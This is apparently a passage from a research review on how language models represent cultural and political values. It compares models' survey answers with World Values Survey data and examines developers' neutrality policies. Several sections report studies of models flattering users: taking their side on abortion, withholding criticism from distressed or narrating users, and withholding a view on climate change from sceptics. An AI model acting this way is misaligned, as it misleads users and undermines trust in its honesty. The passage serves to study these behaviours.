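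Existing studies make the problem worse by matching questions loosely. Jeripity Venkata compares advice about arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, and advice about working abroad with answers about obedience. When GPT-4o independently matched the dilemmas to survey topics, its agreement with these choices was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The size of the gap between advice and local values depends on this matching, and on treating individualism ratings and survey answers as if they shared a scale.

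Even small changes in format can alter the question. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) turned the ten-point question about abortion into the statement "Abortion is always justifiable" and asked models for their opinion of it. A respondent who would rate abortion 7 should disagree with that statement, so giving a permissive rating and disagreeing with the statement would be consistent. Another rewording replaced a question about what the respondent wants from a job with a claim about what Germans want.

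The objection is a good reason not to treat advice as the true opinion behind a rating of 5, but it is a much weaker defence of the model's evenhandedness. More people ask a chatbot what to do about their marriage than ask it to rate divorce, and Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* accepts that replies to such questions inevitably reflect certain values. If the advice consistently favours one side, the model isn't neutral in the situation that matters to the user, even if its survey answers are neutral.

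Researchers could separate respect for the user's choice from a view about divorce by writing each dilemma twice. In one version, a woman wants to leave her husband and her family wants her to stay. In the other, she wants to stay and her family wants her to leave. A model that supports the user's choice would recommend leaving in the first version and staying in the second, while a model that favours divorce would lean towards leaving in both. People would need to answer both dilemmas and the survey question too, to show how closely a person's advice normally follows their rating.

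## When a country is named, do the answers vary as people's do?

When a prompt names a country, models' answers vary only partly as people's do. Most models' answers move somewhat towards those of the country's people, but the people they simulate within a country are too alike, and their opinions on different subjects are usually too closely linked. Showing that a model is pluralistic requires evidence that it can represent different views. Looking for a leaning behind a neutral answer can't settle the question, because a model with no leaning may have no substantive answer to give.

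### What pluralism predicts

On the question about divorce, a steerable model should come close to the Dutch average of 8.2 and the Pakistani average of 2.3 when a prompt names those countries. A simple ratio shows how much of the difference it reproduces:

responsiveness = (model's answer for the Netherlands − model's answer for Pakistan) / (8.2 − 2.3)

A model that answers 6 for one country and 4 for the other has a responsiveness of 0.34. It may be using too narrow a range of the scale, or it may underestimate how much the two countries differ. A model that always chooses the middle of the scale has a responsiveness of 0.

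Distributional pluralism also requires a model's answers to vary within each country as people's do. If a model answers 2 for every Pakistani it simulates, its average is close, but it misses the variation among real respondents, a third of whom didn't choose 1. Researchers can check this with a spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the spreads match, and 0 means the model gave the same answer for everyone it simulated.

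A model can match the average and spread of people's answers to every question and still combine the answers wrongly. Suppose the same half of a population accepts both divorce and abortion, and the other half rejects both. A model that decided each answer by a separate coin flip would match both percentages, but half of its simulated people would accept one and reject the other, which nobody in that population does.

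### Do answers move towards the named country's?

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares four ways of asking the same 101 questions. The first prompt only used the country's language. The second added that the user came from the country, the third told the model to answer as if it came from there, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The study covered 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Spanish with Mexico. Four models answered each combination once, giving 21,008 answers.

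The researchers measured the distance between a country's answers and the model's answer in English with no country named. They then subtracted the distance under each prompt. A positive result means that the prompt moved the model's answer closer to the country's. The largest possible distance is 1.

| Model | Language only | User from the country | Model as a person from the country | Prediction |
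| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language altered many answers but, except for Gemini, moved them slightly further from the answers of people who speak that language. Asking models to predict people's answers worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts naming a country worked about equally well. GPT-5.4's predictions reduced the original distance from people's answers by only about a fifth, and Claude's by about 6%. All the prompts, including those asking for a prediction, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure, which may have weakened the predictions.

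The study collected only one answer for each combination and compared it with a whole population's answers, so these distances could never have reached zero. A single answer also can't show whether a model reproduces the variety of opinion within a country.

A smaller distance doesn't always mean that a model has adapted to the country. A model that answers 10 by default and 5 whenever a prompt names any country will move closer to most of them. GPT-5.4 clearly distinguished between countries on religion, predicting religiosity well above the world average for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and well below it for China, Canada and Britain. It did worse on trust in institutions, greatly overestimating trust in India, missing the high level of trust in China, and placing several low-trust countries too close to the middle.

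The scores also leave out answers in which a model hedged or refused. Gemini has the highest score for prediction, but only 79% of its answers to those prompts were usable, compared with 97% of GPT-5.4's.

Other studies also find that answers shift too little when a country is named. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, placed Google's Gemma 4 31B on the same kind of cultural map that Tao and colleagues used. When the model answered as a typical human, its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. When it answered as an average person from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's position but did not reach it.

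Wang, whose two small models sometimes reversed the response scale, measured the effect of naming the country. For Qwen 2.5-7B, adding the country to a person's age and sex raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But when only the country was named, the simulated averages had 22% of the real spread between countries. Multiplying 0.52 by 0.22 gives a responsiveness of about 0.11, so if two countries' real averages differ by one point, the model's would typically differ by about a tenth of a point. This estimate is rough because both numbers are medians over many questions.

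A model might fall short because it lacks information about the country, or because it can't adopt a view that differs from its usual one. Abels and colleagues' main experiment helps separate these explanations. They turned real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map into short descriptions of each person's values, then had models answer other questions as those people. For most combinations of model and country, this predicted the national average better than naming the country did, and the improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality to the description helped only a little. Models can therefore adopt unfamiliar views fairly well when the prompt spells them out, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from missing or unused information about the country.

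### Matching a country better while flattening its people

Training a model on a country's survey answers would seem to be a natural remedy. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested this on six small open models, using World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. The researchers scored the models with two formulas:

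alignment = average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the matching human answer

diversity = average of (1 − similarity) between the model's answers for two personas from different countries

On ordered scales, similarity is again 1 minus the distance, with the full length of the scale counting as 1. On other questions it is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The researchers multiply both scores by 100.

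Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points in all six models, but diversity fell sharply. The table also shows a second version of the training, which left out the United States and Australia.

| Model | Diversity before training | After training on all countries | After training without the US and Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
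| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| People | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.9 |

Before training, the models typically used two or three different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people. After training, they used between one and two. They also chose the most common human answer more often than before, and in most cases more often than people do.

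The human score of 37.9 reflects differences between individuals as well as between cultures. If half the people in every country answered 1 and half answered 4 on a four-point scale, diversity would be 50 even though the countries were identical. A model that captured national differences perfectly but ignored differences between individuals would therefore score too low. The measure also counts close answers as partly similar, so a diversity of 10 is compatible with 30% of pairs differing by one step on a four-point scale. The scores therefore don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the trained models have a more than 90% chance of answering identically for people from different cultures.

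The prompt may have encouraged stereotypes too. It told the model that others would read its choice, and that its goal was to convince them the choice came from the persona's perspective. The most convincing choice may be the most predictable one. But all the models received this instruction before and after training, so it can't explain the fall in diversity.

On one ordered question, about trusting people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. Only 27% of people chose that answer, while 54% chose "Trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues describe the models' choice as a retreat to a conservative middle option that stays close to most people's answers. But if the 4% of people they don't mention chose the most trusting option, "Trust somewhat" would have had an average similarity to people's answers of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for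 the models' choice. Staying close to most people therefore doesn't explain the choice. The training data might explain it, because the researchers deliberately included varied answers, which could have made the sceptical answer more common there than among people.

"Do not trust very much" expresses mild distrust rather than noncommitment, because the scale has four options and none is neutral. It is moderate in that it is one of the two middle options, but the models applied it to everyone.

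### The same firm answer for everyone

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, examined larger models and an earlier stage of training. Each prompt described a real survey respondent from one of 12 countries in about 60 words, including their religion, their trust in others and how traditional their values were. The models predicted that person's answers to six questions. To see when variety disappears, she followed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B through the training stages that turned it into Tulu 3, a model that follows instructions. The table shows spread ratios, averaged over countries and questions.

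| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After learning from example responses | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After learning from preferences between responses | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| After further training on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss in variation happened at the first stage, which barely improved the accuracy of the predictions and opened a gap between Western countries and the rest. Some of that drop may come from the prompt format, which had to be different for the original model because it couldn't hold a conversation. The original model's ratio above 1 isn't ideal either, since random answers also add spread. For the last row, Ziaei started the survey training from the version trained on preferences, before the reinforcement learning.

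The survey-trained model was the most accurate of the 16 that Ziaei tested, predicting 57.9% of answers exactly. For Nigeria it was right 61% of the time, but its answers had only 11% of the spread of people's answers. Such uniformity helps accuracy. Always giving each country's most common answer to each question would be right 63.2% of the time, with no spread.

The clearest case was a question asking whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The survey-trained model answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also gave answers that did not vary. People's answers varied much more, especially in Kenya, where the average was 3.44 and the standard deviation was 2.95.

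The models failed a test of distributional pluralism by attributing the firmest position on the scale, 1, to everyone. Their lack of variety therefore can't be evidence that they avoid taking positions. Ziaei thinks they learned the socially desirable answer. But 79% of the respondents had answered 1, so a model that guessed the most common answer would also have given 1 for everyone.

A model that gives one best guess per person can't fairly be expected to show the full human spread, because a 60-word description doesn't determine anyone's opinions. Ziaei estimated that a model predicting the average answer of everyone who fitted the same description would retain only 0.31 of that spread. The survey-trained model was well above this ratio for Western countries but below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. She concludes that for those three countries it discarded variation that the descriptions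 supported. However, a model that guesses the most common answer can fall below 0.31 while using all the information it has, because a description may change the average answer without changing the most common one.

Raising the temperature hardly helped. When Ziaei sampled the survey-trained model's answers at random instead of always taking the most probable one, under 4% of them changed. High temperatures also have a cost. Abels and colleagues point out that they pull the average answer towards the centre of the scale, since at the limit every option is equally likely. A researcher trying to restore variety could therefore create a middling average that the model didn't have before. To avoid this, Abels and colleagues adjust the probability of each answer r as follows:

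new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

The temperature, T, widens the spread of answers, and β is set to keep the average the same. The adjusted answers had a spread much closer to people's. This corrects a simulation, but it doesn't show that the model itself represents the missing views.

When Ziaei asked GPT-4o how likely each answer was and then drew answers from those percentages, the spread ratio on the wife-beating question rose from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o could evidently describe disagreement that didn't appear in its single answers. But its percentages weren't always reliable. On the importance of family, which nearly everyone rates highly, they produced twice the human spread.

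Models exaggerate agreement on some subjects but not others. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that estimates a group's shared answers and how strongly its members agree on them. They asked ten models to answer for ten countries under six prompts, giving 60 "respondents" per country, and measured agreement by how much of the variation a single common pattern explained. In the five countries they classed as having a single culture, the models' shared answers about corruption matched people's on 88% of questions, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science, the models also agreed more than people did, although their shared answers matched people's on only 48% of questions. On happiness and well-being, they agreed much less than people did. Because the respondents included ten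 different models, the results describe agreement between models more than the variety one model can produce.

### Do opinions go together as they do in people?

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický introduces the *self-correlation distance*, which measures how much the correlations between answers to different questions differ between people and a model. For people, he calculates the correlation between every pair of questions across respondents. For a model, he does the same, treating each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the human and model correlations for each pair. It is zero if the two sets of correlations are identical.

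The self-correlation distances between the six countries studied ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's 7B model, with reasoning before each answer and random sampling, came closer to American averages than any other setup. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, one of the largest in the English-language tests. Its answers were too strongly linked to one another, particularly on social and political questions.

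A model whose answers to different questions are unrelated provides a baseline. Its distance from a country equals the overall strength of that country's own correlations, which Libovický reports as 1.66 for the United States and 1.11 for Germany. Mistral was therefore hardly closer to the American pattern than unrelated answers would be, and its distance from the German pattern was 1.68, well above the 1.11 baseline. A model that answered at random around the midpoint would give nearly unrelated answers, so it could score better than Mistral on this measure without holding any views.

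Overall, the setups closer to human averages tended to have a less human pattern of correlations. This held for the Mistral and Llama models but not for EuroLLM or Qwen. The models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, which could have strengthened the correlations. None of the prompts named a country, so the study concerns the models' default answers.

More recent models have the same problem when they play particular people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, the profiles of respondents to three American surveys. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. The party a person supported explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation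 in opinions as it did among real people. The differences were largest for GPT-6.1-Sol, but it also answered all the questions at once, which could have made its answers more consistent.

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models answer a questionnaire as employees, the answers were also too consistent. The typical correlation between two questions was 0.36 for text-generating models and 0.22 for people. Decision models, which return probabilities, came closer at 0.28, but their answers mostly followed one general tendency and separated the questionnaire's topics less clearly than people's did.

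Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories made these correlations weaker and more human-looking, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. With these methods, Qwen's simulated people were only 33–59% as consistent as real people who retook the same survey ten days later. Giving each persona a lasting level of interest in politics, its own values and specific disagreements with its party worked better, but the correlations still differed from people's by more than two human samples differ from each other.

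A model can match people's answers to each question separately and still get the correlations between questions wrong. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared a small model told to answer as various groups with versions trained on those groups' Reddit posts. The trained versions better matched the distribution of answers to each question, while the prompted model was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions. Neither came close to the correlations in people's answers. The study calculated these correlations from the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, so they don't show how opinions combine within individuals.

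### Knowing a view and giving it weight

A pollster can predict how Egyptians and Swedes will answer a survey without sharing or respecting either group's views. Similarly, a model might pass every test above by using facts about other cultures that play no part in its own answers. The comparison of prompts suggests that this happens. GPT-5.4 moved ten times as far towards a country's answers when asked to predict them as when the user only mentioned coming from there. In the second case, it had relevant information but mostly didn't use it. Claude's advice in Pourdavood's study also hardly changed with the user's country. This may be reasonable, since someone who says where they live hasn't asked for their compatriots' opinions.

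What a model has learned may also be a stereotype. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the distances between 43 countries in three models' internal states with the distances between them in the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.52 for a Qwen model, 0.34 for a Llama model and 0.28 for a Gemma model. Whether two countries are in the same part of the world, used alone to predict the survey distances, also gives a correlation of 0.28. At least the Qwen model appears to hold information about cultural differences beyond geography, but that information could come from surveys, from what people write about their own countries, or from clichés about foreigners.

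Wang argues that agreement with national averages can't distinguish between these sources. Replacing the country in a profile with a wrong one made Qwen 2.5-7B's answers less accurate than leaving the country out, so the model was responding to the particular country. Yet averaging neighbouring countries' survey results estimated national averages far more accurately than the model did. The model could also barely tell apart people from the same country. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in Gemini and GPT-5-mini. Their answers followed the typical view of people with a given profile more closely than real people's answers do, but correlated at less than 0.3 with the answers of the individuals they were meant to represent.

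A model that caricatures groups exaggerates the differences between them and shrinks those within them. Bang and colleagues found this pattern for American parties, with the gap between Democrats and Republicans 1.4 to 2.2 times too wide. But Wang and Abels and colleagues found that models understate the differences between countries. "Stereotyping" therefore describes the missing variety within countries well, but is a poor description of how the models place countries relative to one another.

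The objection limits what we can conclude when a model passes, but a failure is still informative. A model that can't describe the range of Nigerian opinion is unlikely to represent that range fairly when no country is named. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should ask for percentages as well as single answers, because GPT-4o's answers about wife-beating showed no variety in one format and plenty in the other.

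Representing a view is also a separate choice from giving it weight. A simulation of Kenyan respondents should include those who think wife-beating is sometimes justifiable, but few people would want a chatbot to defend that position in a fixed share of its ordinary replies. A developer can reasonably reject distributional pluralism on such questions, though the model will then favor one side, even if nearly everyone agrees with that side.

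Researchers could test how much weight a model gives to different countries' views by comparing its default answer with its own predictions for many countries. Suppose it predicts average ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 7 for casual sex in four countries. If it weighted those countries equally, it would answer about 4. If it tended to choose the middle of the scale, it would answer 5 or 6, and if it leaned permissive, it would answer higher. The comparison works even if the predictions are stereotypes, because it tests how the model weighs the views it attributes to each country. When the predictions average 5.5, equal weighting and a midpoint habit produce the same answer, so the test needs questions on which the predictions lean clearly to one side. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* collected answers with and without a named country, which would be enough to try this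 on four models.

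## Where does the noncommitment come from, and is it strategic?

Part of the noncommitment is deliberate policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to stay neutral on contested political questions, and they test for neutrality. Some models also state a view to certain users and withhold it from others. This behavior can meet the definition of strategic hedging, but it doesn't show that a model is trying to avoid trouble.

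"Strategic" can mean three different things here, and each needs its own evidence.

| What "strategic" could mean | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The developer decided that its models should be reticent | Published rules, training instructions or system prompts, and signs that the models follow them |
| Training rewarded noncommittal answers, whether or not anyone intended it | The same model, tested before and after each stage of training |
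| The model adjusts its neutrality to the audience or the consequences | The same question with only the audience or the consequences changed, plus a leaning that the model shows elsewhere |

A developer's policy usually reaches a model through training, so a single neutral answer could fit more than one of these descriptions.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one asks why the military isn't making the border safer. Another language model then grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

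- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- declining a political question without a valid reason

The test therefore distinguishes balance from silence, and it penalises both silence and opinions. Under this test, the best answer to "Should abortion be legal?" sets out the main positions without endorsing one, which is a form of both noncommitment and Overton pluralism.

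On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is less biased, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. When OpenAI found bias, personal opinions were among the most common forms and refusals were rare. The grader was a GPT-5 model, so it may have given better scores to answers like its own.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes objectivity as a default that users can override only with explicit instructions, so a model that quietly adopted a user's politics would break this rule. OpenAI gives trust and predictability as its reasons, although one of the document's three general goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". That goal could include avoiding political controversy, but it is so broad that it is weak evidence of that motive.

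Anthropic tests evenhandedness by asking a model for help with opposing positions and checking whether it treats the two requests alike. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Clash of Languages* uses Anthropic's grading scheme, under which a model passes if it helps equally with both requests or declines both equally. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model helped or declined, so the scheme also grades refusals and hedging separately. Scores also depend on the grader. When three language models graded the same pairs of answers, the share rated evenhanded ranged from 86% to 97%.

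According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic uses system prompts and rewards neutral answers in training. That is fairly direct evidence of a policy. The Decoder also concludes that Anthropic is aligning Claude with US political demands. The timing fits, because the company published its score during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI. But a company with customers in every political party has commercial reasons to want neutrality even without that pressure.

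The administration can now enforce its demands through contracts. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the Office of Management and Budget, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. He also told them to write the requirements into contracts, with terms that let them terminate if a vendor refuses to correct violations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the rules in May.

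Neutrality here means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vought doesn't specify whether declining to answer counts as neutral. Refusing factual questions would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to be truthful, but a model that declined every question about values might comply. Agencies can ask vendors which outputs their filters block and how a model should respond when information is "subject to individual interpretation", so they could at least find out about a policy of declining such questions.

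These rules give developers a financial reason for caution, but they can't explain the older results. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were among the ten models that gave middling answers on abortion, and all three came out before the executive order.

### How training could reward noncommitment

Developers often improve a model by having people rank several of its answers to the same question, then training it to produce the kind of answer they rank highly. This can favour noncommittal answers even if few raters want them.

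Suppose 45% of raters prefer a permissive answer on abortion, 45% prefer a strict one, and 10% prefer a noncommittal one, perhaps because their guidelines recommend it. The permissive and strict raters all rank the noncommittal answer second. It beats the permissive answer by 55% to 45%, because the strict raters and the neutral 10% prefer it, and it beats the strict answer by the same margin. If 70% of raters preferred the permissive answer, that answer would win instead.

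Training on these rankings would produce a model that takes sides where most raters agree and stays neutral where they are divided, even if no one had written a list of sensitive topics. Models' answers on homosexuality and abortion fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if a developer had written a rule about abortion, so we can't identify the cause from the pattern alone.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could save a copy of one model after each stage of training and ask each copy the same contested questions. They would also need to know what the raters' guidelines said. Ziaei's comparison of training stages is a useful template for such a study, but it measured how varied simulated people's answers were, not neutrality.

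*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes sycophancy as another effect of the same training. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users. A sycophantic model might stay neutral until the user's opinion is apparent, then take the user's side. OpenAI accepts that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that departs from its Model Spec.

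### Neutral passages in 16 languages

If models adjusted their neutrality to the audience, what they present as neutral might depend on the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* tests this with 11 models and 14 topics, including abstract political ones such as democracy and practical ones such as public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones.

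They converted every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a simple classifier to tell that model's "for" passages from its "against" passages. The classifier scored each neutral passage:

score = 2 × (probability that the passage is "for") − 1

A score of −1 means the passage resembles the case against, and a score of 1 means it resembles the case for. The neutral point is the average score of the ten neutral passages. Because each model writes both cases itself, the researchers didn't have to decide where the political centre lies.

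They then standardised the scores, so that one unit is roughly the standard deviation across all the neutral passages. Changing the language typically moved the neutral point by 0.28 units, and changing the model moved it by 0.09. Replacing one neutral phrase in the prompt with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved it by 0.16. The largest difference between two languages was 1.67 units, between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. Still, 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently.

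Strategic hedging should produce larger shifts on sensitive topics. But when the researchers classified the topics in advance as value-laden or technical, language explained almost as much of the variation on the technical topics (7.1%) as on the value-laden ones (8.1%). Even on public transport, where there is little apparent reason to hedge strategically, the Chinese and Portuguese neutral points were 1.2 units apart, in the same direction for all 11 models.

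Translation might explain some of these shifts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases in the prompts once, and every model received the same translations. An automatic check flagged 29 of the 225 translations of words like "supporting" and "opposing" as possibly having the wrong polarity. The neutral point can also move because a model argues one side more forcefully in some languages, even if its neutral passages stay the same.

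The researchers also compared the neutral points with the values of each language's speakers, using World Values Survey answers from 66 countries on 11 of the topics. They found no significant relationship on any topic. But with only 16 languages, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before correcting for the number of tests, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. There is no sign yet that models shift their neutral points towards local opinion, either to please users or to respect their culture.

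A second part of the study found clearer signs of a leaning. A grader compared the passages for and against each position and judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven, nearly all of them in favour of the "for" side. Gender, immigration and climate change were the most uneven topics for every model. Models also qualified their arguments more when arguing against a position, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and refused to argue against a position 2.9 times as often as they refused to argue for one.

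Some of that caution may come from odd requests, because the positions included "medical services" and "school systems", which hardly anyone opposes. But that doesn't explain why the problem was worst on gender, immigration and climate change. If a model readily argues for environmental policies but softens the case against them, its hedging probably reflects a leaning, though we can't tell whether the softening serves any purpose.

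### Who gets an answer on abortion

Timoneda used 7,500 conversations with six systems to test directly whether neutrality depends on the user. A scripted user first revealed a view over seven messages, such as a strongly conservative, undecided or strongly liberal view on abortion. In some conversations the user revealed nothing. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models classified every reply and scored the positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

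Timoneda counted a reply that described both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, so the reported refusal rates are rates of noncommitment. For comparison, other users asked about pineapple on pizza, a topic with nothing at stake.

| System | Pizza, user's view unknown | Pizza, overall | Abortion, user's view unknown | Abortion, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
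| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 1% | 100% | 92% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 1% | 98% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 6% | 100% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 89% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 27% | 100% | 100% |

Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than a missing ability. This is convincing for Claude and Grok, which gave opinions about pizza but almost never about abortion. It is less convincing for Mistral, which declined most of the pizza questions too. The three high figures for pizza when the user's view was unknown are uncertain because the judges often disagreed about those replies, and the percentages exclude the replies they disagreed on.

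GPT-5.5's results conflict with OpenAI's stated policy, under which the model should depart from objectivity only when explicitly asked. It took a position on abortion in almost every conversation, averaging 6.8 when it knew nothing about the user, 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Timoneda tested the model through the API rather than ChatGPT, which may have extra instructions, but a published policy is still not enough to establish how a model behaves.

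Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of its answers to the conservatives were liberal, so it wasn't simply agreeing with them. It may have been continuing its own earlier argument, since its last reply before the question had always argued for exceptions to an abortion ban, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Changing the user's politics inevitably changes the text the model is given, including its own earlier replies.

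DeepSeek took a position in about a quarter of its abortion answers. That position depended heavily on the user, averaging 8.2 with strongly liberal users and 0.1 with strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek also leaned towards users while they were still describing their views, before it declined to answer the question itself. This doesn't fit hedging well, because hedging requires the model to have a leaning of its own, and DeepSeek's stated view seems to have come from the user.

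Gemma's answers on climate change fit the definition of strategic hedging much better. Gemma took a position in at least 96% of its answers to users who accepted the science or were undecided, but in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics. When it took a position, it stuck closely to the scientific consensus. Gemma therefore gave some users a definite view but often withheld it from those most likely to object, which meets the definition used so far, whatever the cause.

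Policies can change between versions as well. When pressed on abortion, Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users answers that averaged 9.2, but its successor, Grok 4.3, averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with them. Counting every refusal as a 5 hides most of this change, giving overall averages of 5.1 and 4.7. The newer answers fit the stated political aims of xAI's leaders, but Timoneda points out that outsiders can't tell whether the company intended the change.

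### Judging a stranger and judging the user

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a more personal test, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They first asked seven models to evaluate the narrator's actions as if the narrator were someone other than the user, then sent each model the same post as a message from the user.

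When the narrator was the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 28% of its critical judgments, the lowest rate of the seven models, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46%, the highest. The opposite change, from approving of a stranger to criticizing the user, happened in at most about 4% of cases for these two models and GPT-5. Random variation would have produced more of these opposite changes.

This comes close to testing for audience-dependent hedging, because it establishes the model's judgment separately and then changes the audience. But the first prompt asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so a model might have left out its criticism because nobody had asked for it.

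Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the user's message the same and adding information about the user's mood, such as sadness or loneliness. Most of the models became less critical, and Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld criticism 17 to 25 percentage points more often. The models often did this by taking no position rather than by praising the user. This may be a kind response to someone in distress rather than an attempt to win approval, so even a well-controlled change of audience does not establish the motive.

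### Why variation doesn't establish intent

A model can treat users differently without representing any goal. If raters rewarded gentle replies to unhappy people, training would make gentle replies more likely after words such as "lonely", even if the model didn't predict what would happen after it replied. Training could change how a model answers conservative users about abortion in the same way.

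The noncommitment may come from outside the model. Developers can add filters that block a question before the model receives it or change the answer afterwards. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A difference that large on one politician suggests a specific rule, but Google may have applied it through a filter.

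To find evidence of intent, a researcher would have to change only the consequences the model expects. The researcher could ask a model to rate abortion and tell it either that the answer will be deleted or that a newspaper will print it. A model that rated abortion 8 in the first case and 5 in the second, over many wordings, would be responding to publicity. The researcher would also have to rule out that words such as "newspaper" trigger a more formal style, perhaps by using equally public settings in which a firm answer carries no risk. When Röttger and colleagues mentioned bad consequences in their prompts, the Llama 2 models stopped choosing answers, but those consequences were for the user, and the alarming wording could have caused the change.

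### Is it right to withhold a verdict?

Whatever its cause, noncommitment might be the right response to some questions. Venugopal (2026) argues this formally in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*. A question is underdetermined if the prompt is compatible with more than one answer. Suppose student A has better grades, student B has greater financial need, and the user asks who should get a scholarship. The model can't choose without deciding how much grades and need should count, and the user hasn't said.

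Venugopal conjectures that no answer to such a question can have all three of these properties:

- *Strong correctness*: the answer follows from the information given.
- *Strict non-bias*: the answer prefers no candidate without a reason in that information.
- *Decisiveness*: the answer picks one candidate.

The argument depends on only two of them. If the information leaves both students possible, neither "A" nor "B" follows from it, so a decisive answer is incorrect in this strict sense, whether or not the choice is biased. A model that picks a student has added a criterion, and it should tell the user which one. Venugopal suggests a conditional answer, such as A if merit comes first and B if need does.

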